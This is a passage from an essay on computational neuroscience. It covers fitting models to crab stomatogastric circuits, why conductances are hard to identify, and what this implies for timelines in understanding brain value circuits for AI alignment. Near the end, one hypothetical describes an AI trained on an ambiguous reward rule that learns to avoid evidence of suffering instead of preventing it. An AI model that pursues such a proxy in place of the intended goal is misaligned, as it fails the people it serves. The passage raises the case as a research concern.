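The model, called a recurrent mechanistic model, keeps the voltage equation but not the usual equations for individual channels. Ninety-six internal variables follow the voltages with time constants ranging from a fraction of a millisecond to 1.5 seconds. Small neural networks convert these variables into currents, with one network for all of a cell's own voltage-dependent channels and another for its synapse. The model adds a simple leak current to these.

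Burghi and colleagues compared two ways of training the model. In teacher forcing, the model repeatedly predicts the next voltage, 0.1 milliseconds ahead, and restarts each time from the measured one. This is fast, but the restarts keep small errors from building up as they do when the model runs on its own. In multiple shooting, the model runs unaided for short stretches, 3 milliseconds in the best case, before restarting. This takes longer but gave better voltage predictions.

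They smoothed the real and predicted spike trains and scored their similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean the model predicted 80% of the spikes.

| Training method | Form of the synapse in the model | Voltage score | Predicted synaptic currents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Unrestricted | 0.73 | Right size and timing; wrong shape for one synapse |
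| Multiple shooting | Unrestricted | 0.80 | Same problem |
| Teacher forcing | Restricted to behave like a real synapse | 0.75 | One shape very accurate; a small error in the other |

The synaptic currents in the unrestricted models had the wrong shape because the models attributed part of the synaptic current to the neuron's own channels. The total current was still about right, so the voltage was too. In the third model, the synaptic current had to reverse at the correct voltage, and its conductance could only increase as the sending cell's voltage rose. These restrictions largely fixed the problem, but the voltage score was lower than with multiple shooting, so choosing a model by voltage score would have meant choosing one with worse synaptic currents.

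This is the strongest test of the three methods because it compares hidden currents in living neurons with a known answer, but the conditions were favorable. The artificial synapses delivered current at the cell body, where the electrodes were, whereas natural synapses lie out on the branches. The artificial synapses also did not weaken with repeated use, and the restricted model was given their exact reversal potential. The experimenters recorded from both cells in the circuit and knew there were no others to account for. It is unclear how well the method would work with natural synapses, strong electrical coupling, changing neuromodulators or an unrecorded neuron. Burghi and colleagues give scores for the voltages but compare the synaptic currents only as traces, so the size of the remaining error is also hard to judge.

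### Prediction, hidden currents and mechanism

The table compares the evidence for each kind of success, including the single-channel study.

| Study | Cells | Activity | Hidden currents | Unique mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Three model cells, fitted to one crab's nerve recording | Matched the chosen features | Not tested | No |
| Brandoit and colleagues | One simulated neuron at a time | Matched the firing statistics | Not tested | No |
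| Beck and colleagues | One simulated neuron | Matched the voltage | One channel's gating recovered | Only for that channel, with the others known |
| Burghi and colleagues | Two living neurons | Voltage scores of 0.73 to 0.80 | Two artificial synaptic currents recovered | No |

None of these studies identified a unique set of conductances for any living neuron. Two of them aimed instead to describe the range of possibilities. The model of the two GM neurons also combines all of a cell's voltage-dependent currents, including the artificial h-current, into one total. Beck and colleagues note that models of this type do not recover how each gate depends on voltage.

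The total may be enough to predict how the two cells will respond to another injected current, but not what happens when a drug blocks the A-current, because the model has no separate A-current to remove. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* makes a similar point about models fitted to recordings from many neurons, which can reproduce the recorded activity without capturing the dynamics behind it.

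### Narrowing the candidates

Recording the same rhythm more precisely helps only to a limited extent. In the pyloric model of Bauer and colleagues, measuring the period and duty cycles ten times more precisely would narrow the ranges of both the most tightly and the most loosely constrained combinations of parameters about tenfold, so the loosest range would still be 100,000 times wider than the tightest.

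Gonçalves and colleagues estimated eight parameters of a simulated neuron from its spike count alone, then added three features of its voltage, and then three more. The estimates narrowed with each addition, and the most probable value for the potassium conductance also moved closer to the true one. When they analyzed recordings from eight mouse neurons, their estimates were tighter for the sodium and potassium channels that produce spikes than for the leak or the slow channels. Distinguishing the effects of slow channels probably requires longer or more varied stimulation.

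In an undisturbed rhythm, a neuron passes through much the same voltages in the same order every cycle, so currents that rise together keep doing so and are hard to tell apart. Injecting a varying current disrupts this pattern, and Burghi and colleagues included a varying input for this reason. Brandoit and colleagues likewise suggest that responses to controlled stimuli could reduce the ambiguity in neurons that fire continuously.

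Independent knowledge of one component can also help recover a circuit's parameters more than a better fit does. In the two-neuron experiment, restricting the synapse improved the recovered currents, although better voltage predictions had not. A physiologist could get similar information about a natural synapse by measuring its reversal potential separately.

Drugs and hormones are useful only if the remaining candidates respond to them differently. One experiment cuts 1,000 candidates to 200 if they split evenly among five distinguishable responses, but eliminates none if they all respond alike. The two gastric mill rhythms responded alike to the sensory neuron GPR during the opening phase, whereas the hormone CCAP would have separated them at once. Before an experiment, researchers can simulate each candidate's response to every available drug and choose the drug for which the responses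 differ most.

Nobody has compared all these measurements on the same living circuit, so any ranking of them is a judgment. The best first step is probably to record the voltage of every cell while injecting varied currents, since this constrains many conductances at once. Blocking one membrane current at a time should come next, because each parameter set that still fits the recordings must then predict the new rhythm without further adjustment. The experimenter would have to finish within hours, before the neurons' own regulation began to change the conductances.

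## What the record implies for the time needed to understand value circuits

Physiologists have worked on the stomatogastric ganglion (STG) for almost sixty years, but they divided that time among several questions, some of which nobody thought to ask at the start. The table dates five of these questions. The dates are approximate because it takes some judgment to decide what counts as a well-supported answer.

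| Question | First serious attempt | First well-supported answer | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect to which? | 1968 | 1974–75, with two synapses corrected in 1982 | Main connections settled; strengths vary with conditions |
| What paces the pyloric rhythm? | 1975 | 1982 | The AB neuron; its currents are only partly known |
| What do neuromodulators do? | Early 1970s | 1984 to about 1990 | Effects of many single substances known; few combinations tested |
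| Do conductances differ between animals? | 1990, in simulations | 2006–09 | Yes, in crabs; the causes and the extent of compensation are disputed |
| Can researchers predict one animal's response? | 2008, for one neuron | None for a whole circuit | Good voltage predictions for two neurons in favorable conditions |

Researchers got answers quickly when they could remove one part of a circuit and watch the rest. Miller and Selverston published their method for killing single neurons in 1979, and within three years researchers had used it to identify the cell that drives the pacemaker kernel and to correct the wiring diagram. Progress has been slower on questions that killing a cell doesn't answer, such as how much of a given component a cell has or how a circuit will behave in untested conditions.

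Some of the delay had little to do with the difficulty of the experiments. As a graduate student in the early 1970s, Marder applied every transmitter she could buy to the ganglion, and each one changed the pyloric rhythm in a different way. But she wanted to know which transmitters the STG neurons themselves used, and she decided this result wouldn't tell her much about that, so she turned to biochemistry. Neuromodulation became a major subject of research about a decade later. NJIT's *STG Library*, a bibliography of the field, lists a 1983 paper on how a single modulatory neuron alters pyloric cells and two from 1986 on the effects of dopamine, octopamine and serotonin.

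Modelling also raised the question of variation between animals. In 1990 Marder and the chemist Irving Epstein published simulations in which very different conductances produced similar bursts. Two years later their laboratories built a model LP neuron from voltage-clamp measurements. The model depended on currents they could not measure accurately, and whenever they changed one conductance they had to adjust others. They also didn't know whether to use their best data or their average data. Marder writes that these frustrations shaped her laboratory's work for the next 25 years.

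Each of the four answered questions took roughly 7 to 16 years. The whole record is much longer because most of the questions arose one after another, often from the previous answer. A team starting on another circuit today would know to ask all five. It could not work on them all at once, since it would have to find a synapse before comparing it across animals, but it would already know that modulators and individual differences matter. The STG's sixty years are therefore a poor estimate of how long the next circuit will take.

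### Is the pyloric rhythm understood?

Researchers who know such circuits well disagree about this. In a 2010 review, Selverston was more optimistic than he had been in 1980. He judged that physiologists had described several invertebrate circuits in enough detail to explain mechanistically how they work, though few general principles had emerged.

Reyes, Carelli and colleagues (2015) were more pessimistic in *A Modeling Approach on Why Simple Central Pattern Generators Are Built of Irregular Neurons*. They wrote that after about 40 years of intensive study, the origin of the pyloric rhythm was "still not rigorously understood", mainly because the circuit produces a regular rhythm from neurons that fire irregularly on their own. I suspect the two verdicts differ mostly because they rest on different standards.

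Selverston asked for a causal account of which cells and synapses produce the pattern, while Reyes and colleagues wanted a mathematical explanation of how irregular parts make a regular whole.

Stein, DeMaegd and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Combining Old and New Tricks* that researchers were "no closer today" to knowing where the variability in circuit parameters between animals comes from. This understates the progress in theory, because calcium-feedback models show how such differences could arise, but it is fair about the evidence, since nobody has identified the complete feedback pathway in an STG neuron or measured its rates.

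Many of the core questions researchers asked about rhythm-generating circuits in 1996 were still open in 2025, despite major technical advances. Newer experiments have also added complications, such as the finding that one animal can produce a similar rhythm by different mechanisms in different states.

### The case that value circuits will take longer

Value circuits assign worth to outcomes and drive motives such as hunger, the pursuit of reward and social feeling. The argument from the STG is that researchers should need longer to understand these circuits than the STG, because they have more cells, less complete maps, many modulators and an output that is harder to measure. Some of these four comparisons are stronger than others.

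The number of cells is the most obvious difference between the STG and value circuits, but perhaps the least informative. The STG's 30 or so neurons form about 435 pairs, whereas 1,000 neurons form 499,500. But researchers don't need to study every pair if the cells fall into types. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) note that the vertebrate retina has millions of neurons but only about 60 types, each repeated in a regular array. They expect other regions to be less orderly. In the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotional learning, neighboring cells of different types have different long-range connections, so a map of the local wiring would not explain much.

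The lack of maps may be the most temporary difference. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) think a wiring diagram of a whole human brain could be within reach in under ten years, for less than a billion dollars. They also point out that most wiring diagrams show which cells connect but not how strongly.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much can remain unknown after a circuit is mapped. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986. When something touches the worm's tail, sensory neurons called PLM make it move forward. These neurons form 31 synapses with 11 classes of cell, but only one class is essential for the response. That class receives just two electrical and two chemical synapses from PLM, so nobody could have identified it by counting synapses. By 2013, according to Bargmann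 and Marder, researchers had found a role in behavior for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types, but they still didn't know what most of the connections did.

Modulators are a more serious problem in value circuits than in the STG, where they adjust a rhythm that physiologists can describe without them. In value circuits they are often part of what needs explaining, because they help produce states such as stress, mood and arousal. They also spread beyond the synapses, so their targets don't appear in electron-microscope images. More modulators don't always make a circuit less predictable, though. Different peptides reach different pyloric neurons but open the same channel, and *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* proposes that a mixture therefore activates that channel more evenly across the circuit than one peptide would.

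The largest difference between the STG and a value circuit is probably the output. An STG physiologist can measure the circuit's output directly by recording the motor nerves. No nerve carries the value of a meal, so researchers have to infer it from choices, which also depend on much else. A rat that stops pressing a lever for food may be full, tired or frightened, or may have learned that the lever no longer works. Researchers need a separate control experiment for each explanation, and until they have done those experiments, a recording from the supposed value circuit is hard to interpret.

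### When less detail is enough

The argument also assumes that researchers need the same kind of knowledge about value circuits that they have sought in the STG. For many purposes, they may need to know only what function a circuit computes, such as how hunger changes the value of food, and not which conductances compute it.

Research on flies gives this objection some support. Mineault and colleagues describe a simulation of the whole fly brain that reproduces known feeding and grooming behaviors using very simple model neurons connected according to the fly's wiring diagram. In *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system*, Turaga reports that a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits agreed with recordings from 26 studies, with connectivity as its only measured input.

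These successes may not carry over to motives. Mineault and colleagues describe a fly vision model whose builders set the unknown parameters by training it on a visual task. That works because people know what a visual system is for, whereas the goal of a value circuit is what researchers are trying to discover. The feeding simulation is more relevant to motives, but a wiring diagram is the same in a hungry fly and a full one, so a model of hunger needs more than the wiring.

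Large populations may also behave more simply than single cells. Suppose a motive depends on the average response of 10,000 neurons, and each neuron's sensitivity varies by 30% from animal to animal. If the neurons vary independently, the average varies by only 0.3%, and individual conductances hardly matter. But if the sensitivities of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.1, the average varies by about 9.5%, and adding more neurons barely reduces it. A modulator that reaches the whole population could easily produce such a correlation. The objection therefore holds only for differences that are independent across cells, and shared differences may matter more in value circuits.

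Simpler models can work at this scale. Mineault and colleagues cite a model of the mouse visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them biophysically detailed. A version made entirely of simple neurons gave results consistent with the detailed model's. But this only compares one model with another, and the detailed model could itself be missing something.

### A small field and a single case

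Understanding the STG might have taken less time with more people and better tools. Stein and colleagues estimate that about a hundred laboratories work on the nervous systems of crabs, lobsters, crayfish and their relatives, and the STG is only one of their subjects. Most of the animals come from the wild, and researchers have had few ways to alter their genes.

Stein and colleagues propose switching to the marbled crayfish, whose unfertilized eggs develop into genetically identical females. This could help explain why conductances vary between animals, because if genetically identical crayfish raised in the same conditions still had different conductances, inherited differences could not be the cause. But genetic methods for this species were at an early stage in 2022. Injecting DNA into the eggs had failed, and the team had only just got a foreign protein into them.

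Mouse researchers already have such tools and can switch chosen types of neuron on or off with light, which helps them find out which cells matter. The tools help less with the slow questions in the table because, as Stein and colleagues point out, even the most sophisticated molecular techniques cannot detect changes in a membrane's conductance. Worm researchers had excellent genetic tools and a complete map, and they too identified the roles of cells long before the roles of connections.

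The argument's weakest point is that it rests on so few cases. *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, by Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, reports degeneracy in all kinds of organisms. This shows that other circuits pose a similar problem, but not that solving it takes a similar time. Physiologists also chose the STG because it was easy to work on, so it is reasonable to expect at least as much trouble in predicting an individual brain's motives from its cells. But there is no way to convert sixty years of work on 30 neurons into a number of years for a hypothalamus, and the STG record is weak evidence about projects that need less detail.

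### How much detail the alignment proposals need

Some researchers hope that human motives could help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has developed this idea in essays including *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He separates the parts of the brain that learn, such as the cortex, from those that supply innate drives and rewards, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants to know how the second group produces social instincts such as compassion, in case someone builds an AI that learns as the brain does and needs rewards to learn from. For this he needs something like a short program stating which signals trigger which rewards, but not the conductances of the cells that run it.

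Mineault and colleagues sort their proposals by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The table adds an example of each level from the pyloric circuit.

| Level | Example from the pyloric circuit | Proposal for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem does the circuit solve? | Keeping LP's phase steady at different speeds | Infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities it learns to minimize |
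| Algorithmic: by what procedure? | Inhibiting LP for longer when the cycle is longer | Build models that reproduce the responses of sensory systems |
| Implementation: with what parts? | The channels and synapses that lengthen the inhibition | Simulate a whole brain in biophysical detail |

In the STG, physiologists had described the steady phases by 2005, and dynamic-clamp experiments explained much of the procedure behind them in 2019. At the level of channels and synapses, several mechanisms are still possible. If value circuits follow the same order, the proposals that need only the reward rule could succeed long before anyone could simulate the cells.

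Detailed simulation also requires a lot of computation. According to Mineault and colleagues, simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. One minute would take about 30,000 core-hours, or about 300 with the hundredfold speedup they consider theoretically possible. Measuring the properties of each cell type is a larger difficulty, and they say this would have to be done for at least thousands of types.

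The computational level has its own weakness, because systems that work differently can look the same under some conditions. The two forms of the gastric mill rhythm looked alike until a hormone pushed them in opposite directions. Reward rules can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose one person feels better when someone else's suffering ends, and another feels better when the suffering is out of sight. Both will help a stranger if they cannot leave the room, but only the first will help if leaving is easy. A researcher who had watched them only when they could not leave would be unable to tell the two rules apart. An AI with the second rule might learn to avoid evidence of suffering instead of preventing it.

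Looking inside the brain could help distinguish such rules, because each would need different inputs. It would probably be enough to know which types of neuron carry which signals, how they connect, and how modulators change them. This requires less detail than the STG's unfinished table of conductances, but behavior alone can't provide it. Mineault and colleagues doubt that any single level of description will be enough, because it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety. They also warn against copying human motives wholesale, because people favor their own groups and can be manipulated.

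### What faster AI changes

Rapid progress in AI shortens the time in which this research could be useful. In 2024 Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, as a task on which language models still did much worse than people. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in May 2025, but later models have scored far higher.

AI can also speed up the research, but it can speed up analysis more than experiments. The search through 20 million pyloric circuits took months in 2004, whereas the method of Brandoit and colleagues takes milliseconds to produce model neurons that match a spike recording. Experiments on living tissue have to wait for biological processes. A crab ganglion that has lost its modulatory input can take days to recover a stable rhythm, and a marbled crayfish needs 90 to 140 days after hatching before it reproduces. Better analysis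 can't shorten these waits, but it can reduce the number of experiments needed by identifying the most informative ones.

Bargmann and Marder thought in 2013 that the hardest part of explaining large circuits would be interpreting the data, not collecting it. They joked that without new methods, neuroscientists might end up creating "a machine that will understand the human brain better than we can". Such a machine would now be a plausible research tool, but its account of a human motive would be of limited use for alignment until people could test it. Testing it means predicting what a living brain will do under untried conditions, which physiologists still cannot do for a whole crab ganglion.
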